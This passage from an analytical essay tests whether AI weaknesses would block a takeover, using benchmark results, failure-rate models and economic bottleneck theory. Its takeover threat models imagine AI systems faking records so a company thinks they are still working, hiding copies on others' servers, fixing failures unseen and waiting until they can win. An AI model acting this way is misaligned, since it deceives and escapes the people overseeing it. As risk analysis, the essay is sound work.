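A system can fail in an unfamiliar situation even without an opponent. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as success. People can solve every puzzle. According to the April revision of the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI score at release was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

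In July, the Foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In September, it reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), along with a second score of 99.9 per cent for the same model on the same day. The two Astra scores differ because they used different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the puzzle, records what has happened and passes on the model's moves. The lower score comes from a standard harness that doesn't depend on who made the model, which the Foundation uses to compare models like for like. The higher score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the information a model has in front of it. The gap suggests that part of Astra's remaining weakness lay in how its records were handled, which engineers can improve without retraining the model.

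Sceptics have relied on earlier tests in the same series. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 as tests that are easy for people but starkly reveal the weaknesses of leading models. But Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first test in July 2026, so earlier low scores on that test were not evidence of a lasting gap.

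A defender of P1 could reasonably say that the premise predicts progress on a famous test. The companies knew about ARC-AGI-3 and had every reason to improve at it, whereas nobody publishes scores for running a conspiracy. But the Foundation keeps the scored environments private, so a model can't get a high score by memorising answers and needs some ability to learn new rules by experiment. Readers of titotal's essay had made a similar point about people, who don't need special training in every field because they can find the books and work it out. If a model's ability to learn extends well beyond puzzles, P2 becomes much weaker, since a system could learn in situations that its developers never considered. The puzzles are still a favourable case, because nothing in them works against the player and mistakes do no lasting damage.

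A reader who was otherwise fairly persuaded that AGI could learn new subjects thought it might find social skills and long-term planning very hard, as some intelligent people do. Recent evidence counts against the guess about social skills. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Persuasion is suitable for training because its results are quick and measurable. Keeping hundreds of people loyal to a secret plan for years gives much slower feedback, and the study doesn't test it.

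ARC-AGI-3 measures a system's average performance in unfamiliar situations, while the Go experiments look for positions in which a system reliably loses. Poor average performance gives people little protection, because developers who have a test for it may fix it within months. A system with a good average can still have a hidden weakness that lasts for years, but this protects people only if someone finds it and gets the chance to use it.

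Developers might also leave some gaps on purpose. One proposal in the discussion of titotal's essay was to build AI systems without knowledge of a few dangerous fields, such as biochemistry, just as an image generator doesn't need quantum mechanics. The objection was that some company would find a more knowledgeable system more useful and build it anyway. One reader gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome they found attractive, a system that was excellent at safety research but too limited to take over the world.

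### How long systems would stay between the thresholds

Even a wide gap between attempting and succeeding gives little protection if systems cross it quickly. Another reader argued that the first version able to do much at all will already have few enough bugs to be dangerous. Go programs went from beating some good players to beating the best within months.

A program can learn Go unusually quickly because it can play against itself at machine speed. Developers of self-driving cars had to deal with rare events on real roads, and the work took much longer than many people expected. Most steps in a takeover are probably more like driving than like Go. Even so, companies got driverless taxis into service partly by restricting where they went, which avoided some situations the cars couldn't handle instead of teaching the cars to handle them.

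The length of the dangerous period depends on how far apart the lower and higher thresholds are and how fast AI progresses. Suppose systems would take four years to get from one to the other at the present rate. If AI systems made AI research progress three times as fast, they would take sixteen months. Even a long gap doesn't guarantee an early warning, because some system would have to reveal itself during that time. A reader observed that few humans attempt anything likely to land them in jail, and that even psychopaths tend to wait until they can get away with it. A cautious system could also wait.

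titotal expects a warning because he expects some systems to be foolish. titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, takes the name from a video-game character famous for charging into battle before his group was ready. Writers on existential risk usually concentrate on the best system, but a worse one that overestimates its chances could attack first and spoil the plans of the others. He labels all of this as speculation about technology that doesn't exist yet.

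The principle is stronger when more systems make the decision independently. If each of 50 systems has a 2 per cent chance of attacking too early, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 per cent. With five systems it is about 10 per cent. Fifty copies of one model might all make the same decision, in which case the chance would be little more than the 2 per cent for a single system.

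Rivalry could also push systems into attacking early. In another post that Grilo summarizes, titotal argues that AI systems with incompatible goals would threaten each other as well as humanity. A system that can't keep up with its successors might attack immediately, however poor its chances, because it expects to lose anyway. Rival systems might instead cooperate against people first and fight each other afterwards, or spend so much effort stopping whichever one was ahead that none of them succeeded. These scenarios all assume systems that pursue a fixed goal without limit, which titotal thinks are unlikely. If he is right, his argument for early attacks is weaker, but there is also less reason to fear a takeover.

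### Whether many copies could make up for limited quality

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them. He sets aside the question of why they would try. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* similarly imagines a system with the goal of making the earth inhospitable to life, in order to focus on what it could do.

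Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer, and does it no better. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Once training ends, its owner can use the same computers to run copies, and the number that can run for a year is

computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year.

Suppose training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and each copy uses 10<sup>14</sup> a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so with the same number of operations the owner could run more than 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's estimate is several hundred million, based on a report by Ajeya Cotra and the assumption that the system arrives around 2036. That many copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and something like 5 to 10 per cent of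 the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and their numbers might reach billions.

The obvious answer is to switch the computers off. Karnofsky thinks this would make things harder for the systems but would probably not stop them. They could recruit people to rent property and servers on their behalf, or produce false records so that a company believed they were still doing its work. (Either way, they would continue to rely on people for electricity and repairs.)

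His argument starts with AI systems that have human-like abilities in research and planning and coordinate with each other. That deals with the objection that AI may be no better than people, but not with P2, because copies of a model share its gaps. Suppose each copy misses a certain danger 30 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten copies all miss it is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, about six in a million. If the copies miss it because they share a blind spot, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Likewise, running more copies of KataGo would not have protected it from the ring trick.

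Having many copies helps an AI more if the copies receive different training. In the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, one reply to the worry that developers will teach AI systems the skills needed for a takeover was that no single human or AI trains as a specialist in all of them. But a group can have all the skills without any one member having them all. titotal compares specialised AI systems to a relay team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner, which will always beat the best triathlete. He argues from this that future AI may consist of specialised parts under a manager, and would be easier to control because people could replace the manager. But such a team would also have fewer gaps than any of its members, so if people lost control of the manager, P2 would protect them less.

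### What one failure would stop

According to P4, one serious failure ends the attempt. A Go program that loses a ring usually loses the game, but it can play again the next day. A failed takeover would be final only if people noticed the failure, understood its cause and acted in time.

titotal expects them to do so. After a failed attack, people would watch for the plan that the system had tried and put more money into safety research, so each failure would make the next attempt harder. Karnofsky is less confident. He imagines scattered incidents that don't persuade the world to stop using AI, while most systems behave well and wait. Civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, he says, yet people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

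*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the hope more firmly. It argues that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make the sort of clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last moment, so any disaster that could serve as a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. titotal agrees on this but disagrees about whether the warning would help. That depends mainly on how much time remained before a system could kill everyone and how people used that time.

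Grilo tries to quantify the value of warnings. He starts from one death caused by AI per year and assumes that society's reactions make each doubling of the death toll half as likely as the one before. There are about 32.9 doublings between one death and eight billion, so the annual chance of extinction would be 0.5<sup>32.9</sup>, or roughly one in eight billion. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed halving. If each doubling were 90 per cent as likely as the last, the annual chance would be about 3 per cent. Grilo also assumes that disasters grow through every intermediate size, with time for society to react at each stage. A system that waited until it was strong enough would skip most of those stages.

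## How errors add up over long plans

According to P4 of the weak-points argument, one serious failure is enough to stop a takeover. A takeover would involve a great many steps, so even a small chance of failure at each one matters. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the plan needs all n of them, then

chance that the plan succeeds = p<sup>n</sup>.

A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step plan 37 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only 0.004 per cent of the time. This is probably the best mathematical support for P4. However, the same calculation would imply that nobody could build an airport. People do build them, mainly because they notice and correct most of their mistakes.

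### Correcting mistakes

Suppose the system notices 90 per cent of its failures, and a second try works 99 per cent of the time. A step now fails for good only if the first try goes wrong and the system either misses the mistake or fails again. The chance of that is

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109.

The 1,000-step plan then succeeds about 34 per cent of the time. Without checking, the system would have to make about a tenth as many mistakes to do as well. If it detects 99 per cent of its failures, the plan succeeds 82 per cent of the time.

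Detecting mistakes helps a system little if it can't fix them. If the system still detects 90 per cent of its failures but only 20 per cent of its second tries work, the plan's chance of success falls to 0.03 per cent.

The amount of progress a failure destroys also matters. Suppose the plan has ten stages of 100 steps, with no correction inside a stage, and a failure costs only the stage in which it happens. The system would then need an average of about 27 stage attempts to finish the plan. If each failure sent it back to the beginning, it would need an average of about 23,000 attempts at the whole plan. Some gains in a takeover would probably survive later failures, such as money in an account or a hidden copy of the system on someone else's server.

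### Repeated attempts and getting caught

If an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if the first failure alerts people and they shut the system down, the chance stays at 1 per cent. If each failure has a 10 per cent chance of getting the system shut down, its chance of eventually succeeding is about 9 per cent. With the same risk of discovery, the ten-stage plan would have about a 20 per cent chance.

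So the system has to notice its own failures without people noticing them. That is possible when it can practise in private, for instance by attacking its own copy of a bank's software. It is much harder when the step is bribing an official, because an official who refuses will know about the attempt.

Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis in which the same AI agent tried the same task several times. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. If a 1 per cent success rate means that one plan in a hundred always works and the rest never do, repeating one plan a hundred times still gives only a 1 per cent chance of success. To improve its chances, the system would have to work out why it failed and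 try something different.

### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

Real tasks don't come in neat steps, so researchers measure their length in time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is a study from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It tested AI agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software, and measured each task's length by how long skilled people needed to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

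The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of these results. The hazard, or the chance of failing in the next minute after getting this far, stays the same throughout a task. (The minutes are those a person would need.) Success then declines like radioactivity:

S(t) = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>,

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t and h is the 50 per cent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32h, because 2<sup>−0.32</sup> is about 0.8, and the 99 per cent horizon should be about a seventieth of h.

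For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to the 15 minutes METR measured. The model fits Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's results as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The model predicts 93 minutes at 80 per cent.

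One possible explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which can be written as

S(t) = 2<sup>−(t/h)<sup>k</sup></sup>.

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls with time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

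The choice of k matters a great deal for long plans. The last column below applies each value to an imaginary system with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and a plan that would take one person 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

| Hazard | Predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 | Chance of completing the 2,000-hour plan |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 93 minutes | About 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> |
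| Falling as for most AI models (k = 0.6) | 44 minutes | About 1 in 1,400 |
| Falling as for people (k = 0.37) | 14 minutes | About 1 in 19 |

The measured 27 minutes lies between the last two rows. That would suggest that Opus 4.5 resembled people more than other models did, but Hamilton estimated a similar k for it and for the other models. Ord was puzzled by this and suspects noise, since there is little data on any single model. He also warns that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on the 99 per cent horizon. Figures for a plan fifty times longer than the horizon therefore deserve little trust, but they do show that a 50 per cent horizon alone can't settle P4.

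People in METR's data also did better on long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts. Their success rate was about 50 per cent at an hour and a half and still above 20 per cent at 12 hours, compared with a predicted 0.4 per cent. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 per cent, which is the figure for four half-lives, but 12 hours is eight.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he adds that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

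Mixing tasks of different difficulty has the same effect. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. Each group has a constant hazard, but the combined 50 per cent horizon is about 194 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon about 41 minutes. That is about a fifth as long, whereas with a single constant hazard it would be about a third. Hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, while at long lengths nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. A gap like Opus 4.5's therefore doesn't show that a model becomes more reliable as it works. If the mixture explains the gap, the long tasks a model completes are mostly ones that are unusually easy for their length, and a takeover is unlikely to be such a task.

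Zhao proves that METR's curves can't be used to tell these explanations apart, and so looks at repeated runs. If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run, so both should succeed as often as a single run on a task twice as long. For the five leading models in METR's original data, both runs succeeded more often than that. In Zhao's model this means that the hazard rises during a task, as it would if mistakes compounded, but it could also mean that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. The result depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in METR's newer data it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing. There is no strong evidence for either a falling or a rising hazard.

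### The latest time horizons

AI time horizons have grown so fast that METR's tasks can barely measure them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little basis for an upper limit. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

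METR added much longer tasks in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff reportedly found none of them useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

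Most of METR's earlier tasks were also more forgiving than a takeover would be. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) lists differences from real work that METR had acknowledged: a computer could score every task, none involved other agents, and very few penalized a single mistake. An agent that breaks its program during such a task can fix it and still pass. P4 is about situations in which an agent can't recover from its mistakes.

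Results from inside a company look much weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data like these to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's and grow more slowly. The results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counts tasks completed without human help, and its researchers choose which tasks to hand over. Still, a model with a horizon of a working week on one set of tasks can evidently fail at half-day tasks in another.

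### Work with good checks and work without them

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would have needed a full year. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, the job took 11 days, used about 50 automated workflows and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Claude produced more than a million lines of Rust.

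If only one line in a thousand contained a mistake, a million lines would contain a thousand mistakes, and by the formula p<sup>n</sup> the translation would have practically no chance of success. But the agents could find their mistakes, because the old program showed how the new one should behave, the Rust compiler rejected many kinds of faulty code, and Bun already had a large set of tests. By 9 May the new version passed 99.8 per cent of those tests, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz studied the record of changes and found that the agents typically saved new code every nine seconds, although compiling it took minutes. They wrote code well before it was checked and repaired it afterwards.

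Sumner has a conflict of interest because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, but some outside evidence supports his account. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the version number of an unreleased version of Bun, which fits Sumner's claim that the tool already used the Rust version. The agents had human help, though, and kiriz counts 88 changes from Sumner's own computer, including decisions about the program's structure and the final merge.

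In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested work that has no such checks. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers on AI and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

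The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They went wrong when they had to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing. Both began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but within ten hours they had dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

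The agents also had plenty of criticism to work with. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Those reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they noticed their failures but their second tries seldom worked. (Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.)

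Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and found nearly all the same failures. The agents' limits matter less when people supply the judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a November METR study that estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. At Anthropic, researchers can choose the questions and discard the bad answers.

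Good checks don't guarantee success. Both research agents went over a nine-page limit, which a simple program could have checked. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear score, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The two best models gained only about 1 and 1.5 per cent, on a program that people had already made more than twenty times faster. In OpenAI's figures, success rates don't closely match how well the work can be checked either. Its agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users, although they can run and test code.

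Work that passes its tests may still not be good enough for the people who have to use it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests, because the changes were of poor quality or did not follow the project's conventions.

### Which human functions allow correction

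An AI system can correct its errors best when it gets quick, accurate feedback and can try again after a mistake. Programming often meets all three conditions, and so does mathematics when a computer can check the proofs. Online advertising comes close, because a company can try a thousand versions of an advert and count the clicks. The most worrying example for a takeover is probably breaking into computers. It is immediately clear whether an attempt has succeeded, and a failed one may look like any of the many others that a large network receives every day.

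Running a small shop only partly meets the conditions. The day's takings quickly show that a price is too high, but not that frequent discounts have led customers to wait for the next one, or that a supplier is about to lose patience. The shopkeeper finds out months later, when the cause is hard to identify.

Choosing a research programme, governing a country and holding an alliance together are even worse. Their results take years to appear and are hard to separate from the effects of other causes, and a bad decision may remove the chance to try again. The support p<sup>n</sup> gives P4 is strongest for these functions. They also matter most in the later stages of a takeover, which is another reason to expect titotal's wide gap between attempting a takeover and succeeding.

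A system might make up for the poor feedback by using other people's judgement. Employees who thought they worked for an ordinary company would correct the system's business plans without knowing what the plans were for, much as researchers now correct the output of their AI tools. They could do this for any step that looked innocent, but for the rest the system would have to rely on its own judgement or find people willing to help.

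## Replacing human work and institutional decisions

P3 of the weak-points argument is the premise that taking over human functions requires adequate performance in many domains. Most human functions are ordinary work, such as making goods, running companies and deciding who qualifies for a pension. Taking over this work usually means displacing the people who do it, and an AI system might displace a great many of them while leaving others to do the tasks it does badly. Economists have calculated how much those remaining tasks can hold back the rest.

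### How much a bottleneck costs

If a restaurant buys a machine that cooks a thousand meals an hour but keeps its two waiters, it can serve only as many customers as the waiters can handle. Waiting at tables has become a bottleneck task, one that limits total output however well the other tasks go. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. For two groups of tasks, it is

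Y = [a x<sub>1</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − a) x<sub>2</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

Y is total output, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are the amounts of work in each group, and a is the weight of the first group. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work of one kind makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is above 1, enough of one kind can replace the other entirely. If σ is below 1, output needs both. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes

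Y = 1 / (a/x<sub>1</sub> + (1 − a)/x<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> both start at 1, so Y is also 1. AI then makes the first kind of work unlimited, while people go on doing the second kind at the old rate. The term a/x<sub>1</sub> falls to zero, which leaves Y = 1/(1 − a). Output can't rise above this level, which is double the original if a is 0.5 and a hundred times the original if a is 0.99.

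Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general version. If the tasks that AI makes unlimited account for a share s of today's costs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>.

The table applies this formula to several shares.

| Share of today's costs that AI makes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the software industry in the US) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
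| One third (roughly all the work people do at a computer) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Every figure in the table is a real limit, since it already assumes infinite output from the automated tasks. But the limit depends so heavily on σ that the claim "bottlenecks will contain AI" means little without a value for σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3.

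The limit also applies to output, not jobs, so very many people could be displaced even if growth is low. In the second row, with σ at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth even though machines do everything that people used to do at a computer. Everyone who did that work would need something else to do.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that bottleneck tasks, which he calls weak links, slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. He gives the example of a bad actor who uses an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

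In the formula, if a group of tasks has a weight of 1 per cent and σ is 0.5, making those tasks unlimited raises output by 1 per cent, but cutting them to a thousandth of their normal level lowers it by 91 per cent. In practice the loss would probably shrink with time as people found ways round the damage. Human society needs all of its links to work, so an attacker only has to break one. The weak-points argument treats weak links as a protection because an AI system has the same dependence on its own links.

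### How long people would remain the bottleneck

The restaurant's limit disappears when someone builds a machine that can wait at tables. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling on output doubles each time the share of work that still needs people halves. The protection bottlenecks give therefore depends mostly on how quickly they disappear.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the American private business sector had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, it would have lost at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth that followed. The gain came mainly from moving tasks from workers, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The estimated difference in their rates of improvement in the business sector is at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

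These estimates rest on weak data. Nobody records which tasks machines took over in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, in what they call a "heroic measurement". If tasks moved to machines at half the rate the tool reported, the minimum difference would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then ran the model forward. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole business sector, annual growth rises only from about 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income in that version becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income is a sign that the model has left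 out some physical limit. It is not a forecast.)

If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. In the slower version, people could not tell for the next 75 years whether this permanent bottleneck existed, because growth looks the same with or without it until the economy gets close to it.

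In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist takes Jones's work as good reason to expect modest effects on growth in the medium term, even if AI's abilities keep growing very rapidly. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than in any of Jones's scenarios, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

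*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with a different emphasis and much faster results. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive. For example, better software might help design better chips, which then run better software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. New ideas also get harder to find, which works against both loops. If the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh this, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

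A simple series shows how that can happen. Suppose technology takes two years to double, and each later doubling takes 70 per cent as long as the one before. The times add up to 2/(1 − 0.7), so the model fits infinitely many doublings into about 6.7 years. If each doubling took slightly longer than the last, the total time would have no limit, and output would not become infinite in a finite time. Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI, with software research fully automated and only 5 per cent of the work automated in other sectors. It reached a singularity, the point where the model's output becomes infinite, within six years.

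Bottlenecks did not overturn this result as long as tasks were automated fast enough. Jones and Tonetti found something similar, since growth in their model also explodes once the last weak links are gone. The two teams disagree mainly about which evidence to extrapolate from. Jones and Tonetti use decades of data about tractors, typewriters and computers, while Davidson and colleagues use a few years of data about AI. The longer record reflects more of the obstacles that new technology meets outside the laboratory, but none of the machines it covers could do research.

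### Whether physical work would be the last bottleneck

Many people expect physical tasks to be the lasting bottlenecks in replacing human work. According to Moravec's paradox, tasks that people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, can take a machine far more computing than tasks people find hard, such as algebra. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds the paradox to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does all essential work and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

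In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work. The world's computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year, and machines take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. Between those two points, physical workers receive half of all income. If some physical task can never be automated, they continue to receive that share indefinitely.

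If computing power doubled every year, the gap between mental and physical work would close in about 23 years instead of 80. Bara sets σ at 1, where physical work protects workers' share of income but does not cap output. If mental work increased a hundredfold and physical work stayed the same, output would rise tenfold.

Physical work also matters for takeover, because AI needs people to build and repair machines until it is self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines can maintain and expand themselves without human labour. But workers don't control an economy just because it needs them. Electricians, for example, could be well paid to follow an AI manager's instructions.

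### The bottleneck in software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has changed programming more than most other work and programmers leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026). They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using the tools already.

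They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools. The first finishes a line as the programmer types, the second writes and edits code alongside the programmer, and the third works on its own. The effect became smaller at each stage between writing code and giving users a finished program:

| Stage | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
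| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the later stages, where people still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy. They also looked at four large app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. More new apps appeared from the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The data can't show whether the extra apps were poor or users had not yet found them.

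This study is probably the best direct evidence for bottlenecks in AI-assisted work. It probably overstates them somewhat, since a program with seventeen times as many lines isn't seventeen times as useful, and AI tools may write longer code. It also leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be. The bottleneck here is human review, and projects with good automatic checks, such as the translation of Bun, need less of it.

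### When people cover for the gaps

That study shows how a system with serious weaknesses can take over a large part of a developer's job. The tools write code, people catch the mistakes, and the company gets somewhat more software and a very different division of labour. P3 is therefore too strong as a claim about displacement. The system only needs to be adequate at the tasks it takes over, provided someone does the rest.

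*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that partial automation is often the cheapest choice for a company even in the long run, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for people to inspect photographs of damaged cars. A system that handles 80 per cent of the work costs $10,000 a year, one that handles 95 per cent costs $30,000, and one that handles all of it costs $200,000. Adding wages for the remaining work brings the totals to $30,000, $35,000 and $200,000, so the company buys the first system and keeps a fifth of its inspectors.

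Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. At the scale of a single firm, automation made economic sense for about 11 per cent of the wages paid for such tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation. The share rose sharply if one provider sold the same system to every firm in the economy, because the cost of development could be spread over far more customers. Firms that adopted a system then usually automated most of the task, so people would remain in the process, but there could be far fewer of them.

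Their position may also be temporary. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), labour "trains its own replacement" because work produces data as a by-product and AI systems learn from it. For instance, an inspector who corrects the system's mistakes also creates examples of how to avoid them. When tasks depend strongly on one another, the economy needs a lot of whatever machines still do badly, so people do a lot of it and produce the data that machines lack.

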